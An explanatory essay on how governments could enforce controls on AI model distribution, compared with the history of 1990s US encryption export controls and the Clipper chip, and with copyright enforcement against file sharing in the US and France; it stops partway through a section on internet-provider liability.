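# The cost of enforcing controls on AI distribution: surveillance, encryption and worldwide enforcement

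## What controls on AI distribution are, and where they could be enforced

Controls on AI distribution are rules that limit who may publish, host, download or remotely use an AI model. A government can require a licence before a company releases a model, ban publishing the files that make it up, hold websites liable for hosting those files, or bar foreigners from using the model over the internet. People who favour such rules worry mostly about misuse, especially for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and about rival states catching up.

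Since the 1990s governments have tried to restrict encryption software, copied music and forbidden websites, and each time they had to decide where on the path from maker to user to check for compliance. Much of the argument over AI models is about the same choice. Critics hold that a state could keep models from spreading only by monitoring encrypted traffic and private computers, and only if every other state did the same. Supporters answer that a few companies, websites and chip makers control enough of the path to make such measures unnecessary.

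### Model weights, and two ways of using a model

A trained AI model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes them as the parameters that determine a model's behaviour by setting how much importance it gives to different parts of its input. Training a model is expensive, but anyone who has its weights, some fairly ordinary code and suitable chips can run it.

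Most people use AI models without handling the weights, the numbers that make up a model. They type into a website, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's computers send back an answer. The developer of an open-weight model instead posts the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. This is less than open source in the older sense, because many developers who share weights keep back the training data and code, so outsiders can modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

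*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), published by the research company Answer.AI, distinguishes release, which means handing weights and code to somebody else, from deployment, which means running a system that uses them. OpenAI deploys the models behind ChatGPT without releasing them. This matters for enforcement because a company can cut off access to a model it only deploys, but loses that control once it releases the model. The leading American models are available through APIs that their developers, and increasingly the US government, can cut off, as the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* observes, while users can host the leading Chinese ones anywhere. China's draft export controls of 2026 make a similar distinction. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that the commerce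 ministry would leave access through APIs, websites and apps outside the restrictions.

### How long a copy takes

The size of a model file is the number of weights multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one. Developers often train at 16 bits per weight and compress the finished model to 4, usually with some small loss of quality. A model with 2 trillion weights stored at 4 bits each takes up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. A fast home or office connection carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, so it would transfer the file in 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours.

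| Model | File size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion weights at 4 bits | 15 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 2 trillion weights at 4 bits | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| Kimi K3, as published | 1.56 terabytes | 3.5 hours | 35 hours |

These times assume the connection runs at full speed throughout, which real downloads seldom do. The last row is a real model, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its weights in July 2026. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) gives the size of the files on Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish models. According to hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026), the weights use a 4-bit format. That alone would come to 1.4 terabytes, and the rest is presumably numbers that Moonshot stores at higher precision. The files fit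 on a portable drive, so people can also move them without using a network.

The number of people who can use a forbidden copy of a model depends heavily on its size, because they need hardware that can run it as well as the files. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page on Dell's section of Hugging Face lists a server built on NVIDIA's B300 data-centre chips as the compatible machine. Leung (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* that the model activates only about 50 billion parameters for each fragment of text it processes. The selection changes from fragment to fragment, though, so the machine must keep all the parameters available. For now, only people who own or rent powerful hardware can run the largest models. A 15-gigabyte model fits in the memory of a good gaming graphics card, so millions of households can run models that small.

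### What encryption hides and what it leaves visible

Nearly every website now encrypts its connections, usually with transport encryption (TLS), which is behind the "https" at the start of a web address. The user's device and the website agree on keys and encrypt everything they exchange, so the website can read the data but the internet provider carrying it cannot. When somebody downloads a model from Hugging Face, for example, the provider cannot see which file it is.

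With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the receiver hold the keys, so a messaging company such as Signal cannot read the messages it delivers. If two people exchanged a small model this way, in pieces if necessary, neither the internet provider nor the messaging company could see its content.

Even when traffic is encrypted, a network operator can see its metadata, such as addresses, times and volumes. *Network-based Web blocking techniques (and evading them)*, an essay on the internet security blog Educated Guesswork, describes what the operator can still learn and block. A device normally asks the operator's directory (the domain name system, DNS) to turn a site's name into a numerical address, and the operator can refuse to answer. Users get round this by switching to a public directory such as Google's. The numerical address is harder to hide because the operator needs it to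 deliver the data, but blocking it can also block unrelated sites that share it, and the targeted site can move to another address. The site's name also travels unencrypted in the opening message of most TLS connections, though browser makers have been working on an extension, Encrypted Client Hello, that conceals it.

Deep packet inspection means examining more than the addresses of the data packets that cross a network. On an unencrypted connection, the operator can read the whole page. On an encrypted one, the operator can learn the site's name, while that is still visible, and whatever the size and timing of the packets suggest, such as whether the traffic is video or webmail. But Educated Guesswork judges such traffic analysis costly and rather poor at establishing exactly which item a person fetched, which an inspector looking for one banned model would need to know. A terabyte of encrypted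 data could be a model, an office backup or a film archive.

A virtual private network (VPN) hides even more. The device sends its traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server, often abroad, so the local operator sees a connection to that server and the amount of data passing through it. People turn to VPNs quickly when a state starts blocking services. After Venezuela's government blocked Signal and X during the protests over the July 2024 election, Proton's VPN became the most downloaded app in the country, according to the European University Institute (EUI, 2025). However, download counts don't measure how many people got past the blocks.

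### Five places to apply a rule

A government can apply a distribution control at the developer, the hosting site, the network, the user's device or the chip. These are listed roughly by the number of parties the government has to deal with, from a handful of developers to billions of devices.

**The developer** of a closed model sees each account, request and answer, and can refuse any of them. The US government used this control in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models. A letter to one company was enough to switch them off for most of the world. This control ends once the developer releases the weights, because it receives no reports from the copies and cannot recall them. Licence terms still apply, but Özcan and colleagues consider them hard to enforce, citing allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an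 explicit ban.

**The hosting site** sees the files, the account that uploaded them and the addresses that download them, and it can delete a model immediately. It can also look for re-uploads by hash matching, which computes a short code from each file's content and compares it with the codes of banned files. Ordinary hash matching catches only exact copies, and a model is easy to alter. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) counts thousands of model versions on Hugging Face whose safeguards users have deliberately removed, and each altered weight file would produce a new code. To remove every model derived from a banned one, a site would need to examine the models or trust what uploaders say about their origin.

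Cloud companies, which rent out the computers many businesses use to run models, belong in the same category. They know who rents which machines but do not ordinarily look at what customers run on them. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, citing the news site Axios, reports that American officials have considered, among other options, an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on US companies hosting Chinese models.

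A **network operator** has only metadata to go on, so it can block Hugging Face or leave it open, but it cannot pick out one of the more than 200,000 text-generation models that the site hosted in 2025. Blocking the whole site would be overblocking, the loss of lawful material along with the target. To be more selective, the operator must read the content, which requires placing a machine in the middle of each connection that impersonates the website to the user and the user to the website. This works only if the user's device accepts a certificate that authenticates the machine as the website. Employers install such certificates on staff computers, but when Kazakhstan tried to make its citizens install one, browser makers blocked it, as Educated Guesswork recounts. Inspecting content on the network therefore depends on control over the device.

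**The device** is a possible point of enforcement because software with sufficient privileges can read a file there after the browser has decrypted it. Client-side scanning uses this access to check content on the user's machine before encryption or after decryption. However, Educated Guesswork advises anyone whose computer runs a third party's monitoring software to assume that the third party controls the whole machine. Once a model has been copied and is running offline, the device is almost the only place left to enforce controls, because the machine sends out no traffic that a network or website could detect. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises this problem with American proposals to ban Chinese models, asking how a ban would apply to a US company that runs one on its own servers.

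**Chips** are one place to enforce controls, because a model can't run without hardware. A state can restrict sales of advanced chips or require manufacturers to build in mechanisms that report on or limit their use. Sales restrictions don't require reading traffic. Built-in mechanisms would have to be in every manufacturer's products, or buyers would switch to a firm that left them out. Chip controls affect large training runs most directly and hardly affect a small model that runs on a gaming card. Yo Shavit, a researcher who has proposed chip-level checks on training, wrote that enforcing such rules exhaustively would mean "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers", which he called ethically unacceptable.

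### The critics' argument

The quotation from Shavit is taken from Howard (2023), *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a critical review of a white paper that proposed licensing and safety standards for the most capable models. Jeremy Howard co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai. The other main source is Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), *AI as Normal Technology*, written by two Princeton computer scientists and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

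1. Weights are files. Howard calls models "just a bunch of numbers", which people can copy trivially and pass to their friends for nothing.
2. Files travel encrypted. A network operator learns where a download comes from and how big it is, and a VPN conceals the true source.
3. A state that means to catch the copies must therefore inspect content or devices. Howard goes all the way with this: in his view only the bombing of unauthorised data centres and "global surveillance of all computers" could guarantee the compliance that the white paper seeks.
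4. One unwatched country defeats the rest, since a copy published there is available everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that limiting who has powerful AI would take unprecedented international coordination, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered worldwide surveillance as a response to dangerous technologies in general.
5. The public pays in privacy, because officials look into its computers and messages, and in free expression, because the state decides what researchers and companies may publish.

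Neither Howard's essay nor Narayanan and Kapoor's passage on enforcement discusses encrypted traffic. That step comes from network engineering and is the best documented of the five. The argument depends mostly on the third step, where Howard asks what it would take to *ensure* that nobody gets hold of a dangerous model, so a single leaked copy counts as failure. He adds in a footnote that he means AI powerful enough to justify such regulation in the first place. If the goal is to prevent every leak, his conclusion is hard to avoid, but it is much less informative about a rule meant to make copies rare or inconvenient.

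Howard also argues that limits on computing power must fail because people around the world could pool their graphics cards to train a model. This was a projection, and his precedents, Folding@home and SETI@home, used volunteers' computers for scientific calculations, which is very different from training a leading AI model.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends less on people copying models than on people re-creating them. They write that the methods for building capable models are widely known and that training keeps getting cheaper. Malicious actors can ignore licences, and surveillance of data centres becomes less practical as training needs fewer machines, so effective restrictions would require "increasingly draconian measures". This problem is separate from leaked files, because inspecting downloads would not stop a foreign laboratory from training a comparable model of its own.

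The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) compares AI with nuclear weapons. It argues that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, while AI has no such physical bottleneck. True enforcement, it says, would mean restricting open weights and even API access to capable models, with the government holding continuing authority over releases. It estimates that the best closed models lead publicly available ones by a few months at most. The US government's evaluators found a somewhat longer lead. According to the National Law Review, in May 2026 they judged one Chinese open-weight model to be about eight months behind the frontier, and in July they rated another as comparable to a US model released about six months earlier.

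Kapoor and Narayanan call American export controls on chips a modest intervention and see some use in giving defenders early access to new models. They do not claim that all controls lead to surveillance. They ask anyone who wants further controls to say where they would stop, whether at restrictions on open weights, approval of each release, or limits on where researchers may travel.

Supporters of controls reply that a rule can be worth having even if it doesn't stop every copy. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, written during that summer's dispute over whether a ban on Chinese models was enforceable, MacCarthy (2026) notes that governments outlaw guns and copyright infringement without catching every offender. He adds that US law reaches the hosting sites and cloud companies on which most users depend. He thinks a ban on models that failed a safety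 test would drive them underground, and that the remaining gap would be offshore, which he looks to cooperation with China to close.

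## The American controls on encryption software, 1991 to 2000

The 1990s controls are a test of MacCarthy's view that a rule can be worth having even when some people get around it. For most of that decade, the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Americans could write, sell and use encryption of any strength at home, but anyone who sent it abroad without a State Department licence risked prosecution under the arms-trafficking laws. The government counted posting a program on the open internet as sending it abroad. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the same laws covered rocket launchers and nuclear weapons. In 1994, as a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, Matt Blaze found a flaw in the government's proposed alternative to these controls.

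### Licences and weak keys

A committee of 16 experts, 13 of them cleared to see classified material, studied the licence system for the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) and found that it had two purposes. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, though senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to listen in would shrink in the long run. The other was to learn what companies were building. American firms had to show an encryption product to the government before selling it abroad, and the government's answers influenced what reached the world market.

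The State Department explained its fears in a written statement to the courts, which Judge Betty Fletcher quotes at length in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). It said that foreign armies had always used encryption to hide their messages, and that terrorists and drug smugglers could now do the same. It expected American intelligence agencies to be able to read less as more good products reached the market.

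In practice, officials sorted products largely by the length of their keys. A key is a number, and an eavesdropper who lacks it can try every possible value until one works. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles that number, so trying every 80-bit key takes about 1.1 trillion times as long. From 1992, companies could export mass-market software with 40-bit keys under the Commerce Department's lighter rules, which generally required no advance approval.

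If such software used public-key methods for key exchange, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key, the numbers in those methods could also be no longer than 512 bits. These numbers must be much longer than the secret keys they protect, because the arithmetic problems behind public-key methods have shortcuts. Banks and the foreign branches of American firms could usually get licences for stronger products. The State Department published the technical conditions in its newsletter and could change them without asking for public comment.

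This worked well enough on software companies, which had offices, sales contracts and a lot to lose. The government had much less power over foreign customers. The committee lists lawsuits, bans on further purchases and diplomatic pressure as ways to stop those customers from passing products on. The government did use these methods, but the committee calls them cumbersome, uncertain and slow.

### PGP, and the same code on paper

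The licence system was designed on the assumption that encryption came from companies. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email and files with keys far stronger than the export rules allowed. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. Others had similar trouble. According to the court declarations that Fletcher summarises, one person had broken the rules by posting an encryption program online, and Peter Junger, a law professor, had censored his own work for fear of breaking them.

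In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book. The government did not require a licence to export books. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of a later version and rebuilt the program from it.

Philip Karn, a software engineer, had already tested this distinction. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code for several ciphers. Within three weeks the department told him that its export controls did not cover the book. He then asked about a diskette holding the same code. The department classified the diskette as a munition, and his last appeal failed in June 1995, fifteen months after he applied.

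Karn sued and lost. Judge Charles Richey (1996) ruled in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* that Congress had barred the courts from reviewing what officials put on the munitions list. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the code, but upheld the rule because it was aimed at what the diskette could do, not the ideas on it. Karn had objected that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey left the President to weigh that objection, but added that without the rule foreign intelligence targets would have more encryption products to choose from. He also noted that Karn had admitted that turning the printed code into a working program took more time and effort than using the disk.

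That difference in effort mattered less as scanners improved. When the Commerce Department took over the controls in 1996, it kept the exemption for print but reserved the right to restrict source code printed so that a machine could easily scan it. This trick would be much harder with model weights. A 15-gigabyte model, encoded as plain text and printed at 3,000 characters a page, would fill nearly 7 million pages, while the source code at issue in *Bernstein*, the best known of the court cases, took up fewer than four.

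Enforcement consisted mostly of licence applications and the threat of prosecution, and neither required officials to inspect private traffic or home computers. The government accepted that encryption code would leak and tried to keep it out of mass-market products. Government agencies asked for a way into private communications to keep their wiretaps working rather than to enforce the controls.

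### The Clipper chip and key escrow

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a key escrow scheme, under which the state can obtain a copy of the keys to encrypted communications. Companies could build strong encryption into their products and export them freely if they used Clipper, a government-designed chip that allowed the police to decrypt the communications.

The plan began with a device that AT&T announced in 1992, which fitted between a phone and its handset and encrypted calls to anyone else who had one. According to Blaze, the government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hurriedly designed a replacement for the device's encryption. AT&T agreed to switch, and in return the government promised to buy a significant quantity of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each.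 AT&T recalled the original model.

The new system worked as follows.

1. Every Clipper chip had a serial number and its own permanent key, the unit key. Two agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and an office of the Treasury Department, each held one share of it. Combining the shares bit by bit produced the unit key, while one share alone revealed nothing.
2. At the start of a call the two devices agreed on a fresh 80-bit session key, which encrypted the conversation.
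3. The chip then built a Law Enforcement Access Field of 128 bits. This held the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits), the serial number (32 bits) and a checksum, a short code for detecting errors or tampering (16 bits). The chip encrypted all of it with a "family key" common to every Clipper chip, and sent it ahead of the conversation.
4. The receiving chip refused to decrypt anything until it had a valid access field.
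5. Police with a warrant recorded both the field and the call. They opened the field with the family key, read the serial number and took it to the two agencies. With the two shares they rebuilt the unit key, used it to recover the session key and decrypted the call.

The arrangement depended on step 4, because a caller who could leave out the access field would have strong encryption without a back door. Blaze set out to see how the chips enforced that step. The NSA had given him a sample plug-in computer card containing a related chip and, to his surprise, agreed that he could publish whatever he found.

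He found that the receiving chip could check only whether the checksum matched the current session. It did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not tell whether the encrypted session key was genuine, and it could not confirm the serial number. The checksum was 16 bits long, so about one random field in 65,536 would pass. A user could therefore feed random fields to his own chip until it accepted one, and send that. The other party's device would work normally, but police who opened the field would find a meaningless serial number and a useless key. The *New York Times* put the discovery at the top of its front page.

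NIST (1994) replied that the technology met its basic design objective of secure communication that still allowed lawful wiretaps, and stressed that private use was voluntary. An AT&T spokesman argued that the trick suited stored messages and email but would not work on the telephone, because the chip produces the field in real time and the caller cannot access it. These replies give some reason to doubt that the attack was a practical way to make phone calls, but they do not address a second problem that Schneier raised in a later edition of *Applied Cryptography*. If a caller managed to send another person's valid field, the police would identify the wrong speaker, and even the possibility of this would give defendants an argument in court.

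Blaze doubts that a longer checksum would have saved Clipper. Criminals had no reason to buy a system that the government had announced it could read when they could download PGP for free. The government insisted that escrow was voluntary, which made it easier to accept but much less useful, since only a ban on the alternatives could have kept criminals from using them. The store of keys would also have been a very attractive target for thieves. Clipper required a special chip in every device, while by the 1990s software could encrypt at almost no extra cost. AT&T was the only company that produced a full product based on Clipper.

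The government tried again under the name "key recovery", in which outside companies might hold the keys. Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists examined these plans in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). The conclusion of the 1998 edition, reproduced in Living Internet's *Encryption Key Recovery Systems*, calls the costs and risks "very substantial" at the scale the police wanted and puts the burden of proof on the idea's supporters. It also warns that expensive or awkward encryption would discourage people from protecting networks that were becoming more vulnerable.

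Part of the risk comes from storage. If two devices agree on a new key for every call and then erase it, there is no key left to steal. Escrow removes that protection, because somebody must keep the means of recovering every user's key for as long as the police might want it, even though the great majority of users will never be investigated.

### What the courts decided about source code

While Clipper was failing, Daniel Bernstein was challenging the licence system in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, partly to make a political point. The rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which produce the short codes used in hash matching. Snuffle showed how to turn any of several public hash functions into an encryption system. He asked the State Department whether he could publish it, and officials said he needed a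 licence for the source code, an explanation in plain English and the academic paper. They dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued in 1995.

Bernstein's lawyers argued that the licence was a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, which American courts presume unconstitutional. Judge Marilyn Patel agreed in December 1996. By then President Clinton had moved control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. Bernstein's lawyers presented the new Commerce rules as a response to his victory, but Justice Department lawyer Coppolino pointed out in a later filing that the President had announced the move three weeks before the ruling.

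The new rules were almost as strict. They defined "export" to include giving software to a foreigner inside the United States (a "deemed export") and posting encryption software on the internet without precautions to keep foreigners out. The exemptions for software that was already public or available from foreign sources did not cover encryption software. The agencies had 90 days to decide on a licence or pass the application to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision.

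In August 1997 Patel struck these rules down too, and in May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states upheld her ruling two to one. Fletcher wrote for the majority that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, to state ideas precisely enough for others to test. She rejected the government's argument that source code is different because it can control a machine, writing that expression keeps its protection even when it has a useful function.

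She also stressed that the ruling was narrow. The rules failed because they applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked deadlines and judicial review. A licensing scheme with proper safeguards might have survived. The court did not hold that all software is speech, and it expressed no view on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. That open question now matters to the dispute over whether model weights are speech. The judges also did not consider whether a danger to national security could justify a ban, because the government had not claimed that Snuffle posed an immediate threat to it.

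Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, considered encryption source code a tool. A few academics read it for its ideas, he wrote, but most people who receive it want only to encrypt messages. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules as unconstitutional when applied to his own work, but would not have struck them down for everyone. This second objection to the majority is the more serious one, because under it the government could have kept controlling PGP without restricting professors.

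On 30 September 1999, less than five months after the ruling, Chief Judge Hug (1999) ordered a larger panel to rehear *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* and withdrew the opinion, so it binds no court. The rehearing never took place. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and in April the judges sent the case back to Patel.

A week before that, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio decided the case of Junger, the law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department had told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but would need a licence for an electronic version if it included controlled software. Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000), in *Junger v. Daley*, wrote for a unanimous court that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.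 He compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can.

That opinion still stands, but it did not strike down any rule. The judges held that courts should consider source code's practical function when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The government would have to prove that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way", and the record did not settle whether it could. The judges returned the case to the trial court to consider the new rules.

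### The retreat of January 2000

The January 2000 rules let companies export mass-market products with strong encryption without a special licence, and made it much easier to publish source code online. But according to Martin, most encryption software in electronic form still needed a licence unless an exception applied, and putting it on the internet still counted as an export unless the publisher took steps to keep foreigners from getting it. Authors who posted source code under the new rules had to notify both the Commerce Department and the NSA, but not if they printed the same code on paper.

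Bernstein continued to challenge the remaining rules. *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly* (McCullagh, 2003) reports that in October 2002 Coppolino told Patel the government would not use the rules to prosecute cryptographers doing legitimate research, and that she dismissed the case in October 2003. *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (Brausch, 2016) instead reports that Patel ruled in July 2003 that Bernstein lacked standing to sue. On either account, she never decided whether the remaining rules were constitutional. Bernstein's lawyers complained that the government had kept changing the regulations to derail the case.

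Several pressures pushed the government to loosen its controls, and the court rulings did not require it to go as far as it did. McCullagh reports that many people credit the courts with the change, and the timing fits, since the government rewrote its rules while it faced a rehearing in one appeals court and a pending decision in another. Blaze puts more weight on the market, where encryption was becoming so cheap that nobody would pay extra for an escrowed version. The National Research Council committee had already urged the government in 1996 to support the broad use of cryptography.

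### Weak keys that outlived the rules

The controls applied to exports, but the National Research Council committee found that they had also reduced the supply of strong encryption products inside the United States. A company that wanted to sell one version everywhere had to make it weak enough to export, and a company that built two versions had to pay for both. The committee thought American firms had more to gain from using cryptography in their own business than from selling it, so counting only lost sales would miss much of the damage. Blaze adds that engineers were designing the basic technology of the web in those years, while the people best able to secure it were busy fighting over key escrow.

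The most concrete damage from the controls came to light in 2015. It began in the mid-1990s, when the designers of the protocols that became TLS had to make American browsers and servers work with weaker exported ones. They added "export-grade" options, with 40-bit keys and 512-bit key exchange. When a browser connects to a server, it lists the options it supports and the server picks one. After 2000 hardly anyone needed the weak options, but many programs kept them because removing old code can break something and leaving it in seemed harmless.

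Researchers showed in 2015 that export-grade encryption still put connections at risk. In the attack known as FREAK, an attacker who could alter traffic between browser and server changed the browser's opening message so that it requested export-grade encryption. A server that still offered it replied with a 512-bit key. The browser should have rejected this key because it had not requested a weak one, but a bug in several widely used programs made them accept it. By 2015 anyone could break a 512-bit key in hours on rented computers, and many servers used the same key for long periods. After breaking the key, the attacker could recover the connection's secrets and read or change its traffic.

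Logjam, which researchers announced two months later, used a similar downgrade against another method of key exchange, Diffie-Hellman. This time the flaw was in the protocol. The server signs the numbers it sends but not the choice of option, so the browser cannot tell that somebody has switched the connection to the export version. Many servers also used the same few prime numbers, and after one long calculation for a given prime, an attacker could quickly break individual connections that used it.

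Both attacks require the attacker to be on the network between the two computers, and software makers fixed them by making their programs reject short keys. The makers bear some of the blame, because they could have deleted the export options fifteen years earlier. But the options existed only because of the export rules, and they exposed Americans as well as the foreigners whose messages the government had wanted to read.

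### What the delay was worth

The government's best argument is that it only ever wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption. If foreign targets used 40-bit products for several more years, American agencies could keep reading their communications for that long, which would be useful even if strong encryption eventually spread. The National Research Council committee accepted part of this argument. It concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" on the worldwide spread of cryptography, and that they could slow the spread of products but could not contain knowledge. This limited claim is plausible because, although PGP was available to anyone who looked for it, most people use whatever encryption comes built into their software, and for much of the decade that was weak or missing.

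Nobody outside the agencies can say how much intelligence the delay produced. The committee was better placed than most to judge, because 13 of its members were cleared to see classified material. Those members concluded that the classified details mattered for particular operations but were not essential to the policy debate. The committee as a whole concluded that the advantages of more widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Its conclusion deserves more weight than the complaints of software companies, which had sales at stake.

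The police had warned that without escrow, encryption would make their wiretaps useless. According to Blaze's reading of the federal wiretap report for 2010, a decade after the controls loosened, investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 cases, and it never kept them from the evidence. He explains that encryption prevents mass interception but does much less to protect a chosen target, whose messages and keys usually sit unprotected on a computer that investigators can reach. The figures predate the spread of the encrypted messaging apps that British and European officials now want access to. They also cover only criminal wiretaps, while the export rules existed mainly to protect the interception of foreign communications, for which the government publishes no comparable count.

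## Enforcing copyright against file sharing

The export rules on encryption fell mainly on publishers and software companies. Copyright owners have had to deal with the public directly, because for most of this century people have copied music and films from one home computer to another. Copyright owners have joined file-sharing networks to see who is there, sent warnings through internet providers, and recently made providers block the servers that supply pirated football streams. These measures haven't weakened anyone's encryption, but much of the burden has fallen on people and websites that had copied nothing.

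### How to watch a swarm

Napster, the first popular service for swapping music, kept a central list of which user had which file, so the record industry could sue Napster. Later networks such as BitTorrent depend on no single organisation. *Challenges and Directions for Monitoring P2P File Sharing Networks* (Piatek, Kohno and Krishnamurthy) explains that this left copyright owners to pursue users one at a time.

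BitTorrent spreads a file by having each downloader also upload it to others. To share a film, someone makes a small torrent file containing the film's name and size and the address of a tracker. The tracker is a server that lists the people currently sharing the film, known as a swarm. When a new user opens the torrent file, the user's program contacts the tracker, which adds the user's internet address to the list and sends back a random selection of the other addresses. The program then swaps small blocks of the film with several of those users until it has the whole film. The person who started the swarm may need to send each block only a few times.

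Anyone with the torrent file can join, including a company that a film studio has hired to watch. Encrypting the traffic between members doesn't protect them from this company, because it is itself one end of the connection. With indirect detection, the company accepts the tracker's list of addresses. With direct detection, it connects to each address, downloads a block and checks that the block comes from the film. It then sends a takedown notice to the internet provider or university that the address belongs to, naming the file, the address and the time. In the United States, these notices take their form from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The company doesn't know who the user is, because only the provider can match the address to a customer.

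### Takedown notices for printers

Piatek and colleagues discovered the weakness of indirect detection by accident. In August 2007, while they were collecting data for a different study, their computers asked trackers about 55,523 swarms but never uploaded or downloaded any of the files. Their university still received 122 takedown notices. In May 2008 they repeated this deliberately with 27,545 swarms and drew 281 notices, more than four times as many per swarm.

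The researchers also tried to trigger notices against machines that had never taken part in file sharing. Some trackers let a user give an address other than the one the request comes from, a feature meant for people behind shared connections. The researchers used it to enter the addresses of three networked printers, a wireless access point and a desktop computer. Of the 281 notices, 18 were for these five devices, including nine for the printers. The rest were for the computers that had sent the requests, which had not shared anything either.

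Attempts to frame another internet user worked in only about 5 percent of swarms, because most trackers ignore the address a client states. But people can also be wrongly accused by accident. When someone sharing files leaves a café, its network may give the same address to the next customer while the tracker still lists it.

Direct detection would not have implicated the printers, but the researchers estimated that using it on their 2007 swarms would have taken 25 terabytes of traffic in a month, compared with 2.5 terabytes for asking the trackers. They warned several monitoring companies and expected them to change their methods, so the 2008 error rate is weak evidence of how often notices are wrong today. Even direct detection identifies only a connection, so if a family leaves its wireless network open, the person sharing the film may be a neighbour.

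Monitors also have to avoid being noticed. A monitoring company stands out because it appears in many swarms. On one day in May 2008, 80 percent of the 1.1 million addresses that the researchers saw each appeared in only one. Trackers also blocked some of the researchers' machines for sending requests too often. The researchers thought the need to avoid notice was why the complaints they received mostly concerned new films and software, although they had joined plenty of swarms for older works.

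### France's 13 million warnings

In 2009 France set up a public agency, Hadopi, to run a system called graduated response. Copyright owners' contractors collected the IP addresses of suspected file sharers, and Hadopi warned the account holders. A second offence brought a second warning, and people who persisted could be referred to a prosecutor.

Each stage of the system reached far fewer people than the one before. According to TorrentFreak, a news site that covers file sharing, copyright owners were filing about 70,000 complaints a day in 2015, and Hadopi acted on around half. In June, 231,000 account holders received a first warning, 21,400 received a second, and 104 reached the third stage. By late 2017 the courts had decided 583 cases, of which 189 ended in a criminal conviction and the rest in a small fine, a caution or something similar (TorrentFreak, 2017). The agency's annual report,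 *Bilan d’activité 2019*, counts nearly 13 million warnings in ten years.

TorrentFreak (2020) put the cost of Hadopi at €82 million of public money, against €87,000 in fines. The French news site Next INpact calculated the first figure, and budget figures from parliament support it. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 65836*, the MP Laure de La Raudière told the culture minister that Hadopi had €6 million from the state in 2014, plus €2.5 million from its reserves, and €6 million in 2015. Another parliamentary question gives €12 million for 2011. These numbers fit an average of about €8 million a year. The figure for fines is harder to check, but it is plausible for a few hundred court cases with a usual maximum of €1,500 each.

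Fines are a poor measure of what Hadopi's budget achieved, because the agency was not founded to raise revenue. Besides sending warnings, it had to promote services that offer content legally and study how people use them. Its whole budget divided by the number of warnings comes to a little over €6 per warning, excluding what copyright owners paid their contractors.

Hadopi's best evidence is that in 70 percent of cases it saw no repeat after the first warning. But the MP who gave the 2011 figure complained that users had merely moved from peer-to-peer networks to direct-download sites such as Megaupload, which the contractors could not watch. Hadopi could not distinguish people who gave up piracy from those who switched to a VPN or a download site, or whom the contractors missed the second time. The share who stopped must therefore be lower than 70 percent, by an unknown amount.

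Something similar happened in the United States, where the record industry sued more than 30,000 individuals. Lantern, which makes anti-censorship software, says in its summary of a 2011 paper by Seltzer that users moved to anonymous channels and to small networks whose members vetted one another.

### What American internet providers have to police

Sony and other record companies then sued Cox Communications, an internet provider with millions of subscribers, for keeping customers it knew were pirates. Their main evidence was more than 163,000 notices from the monitoring firm MarkMonitor. Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026) describes their argument that Cox kept repeat offenders for their subscription fees while cutting off customers who didn't pay.

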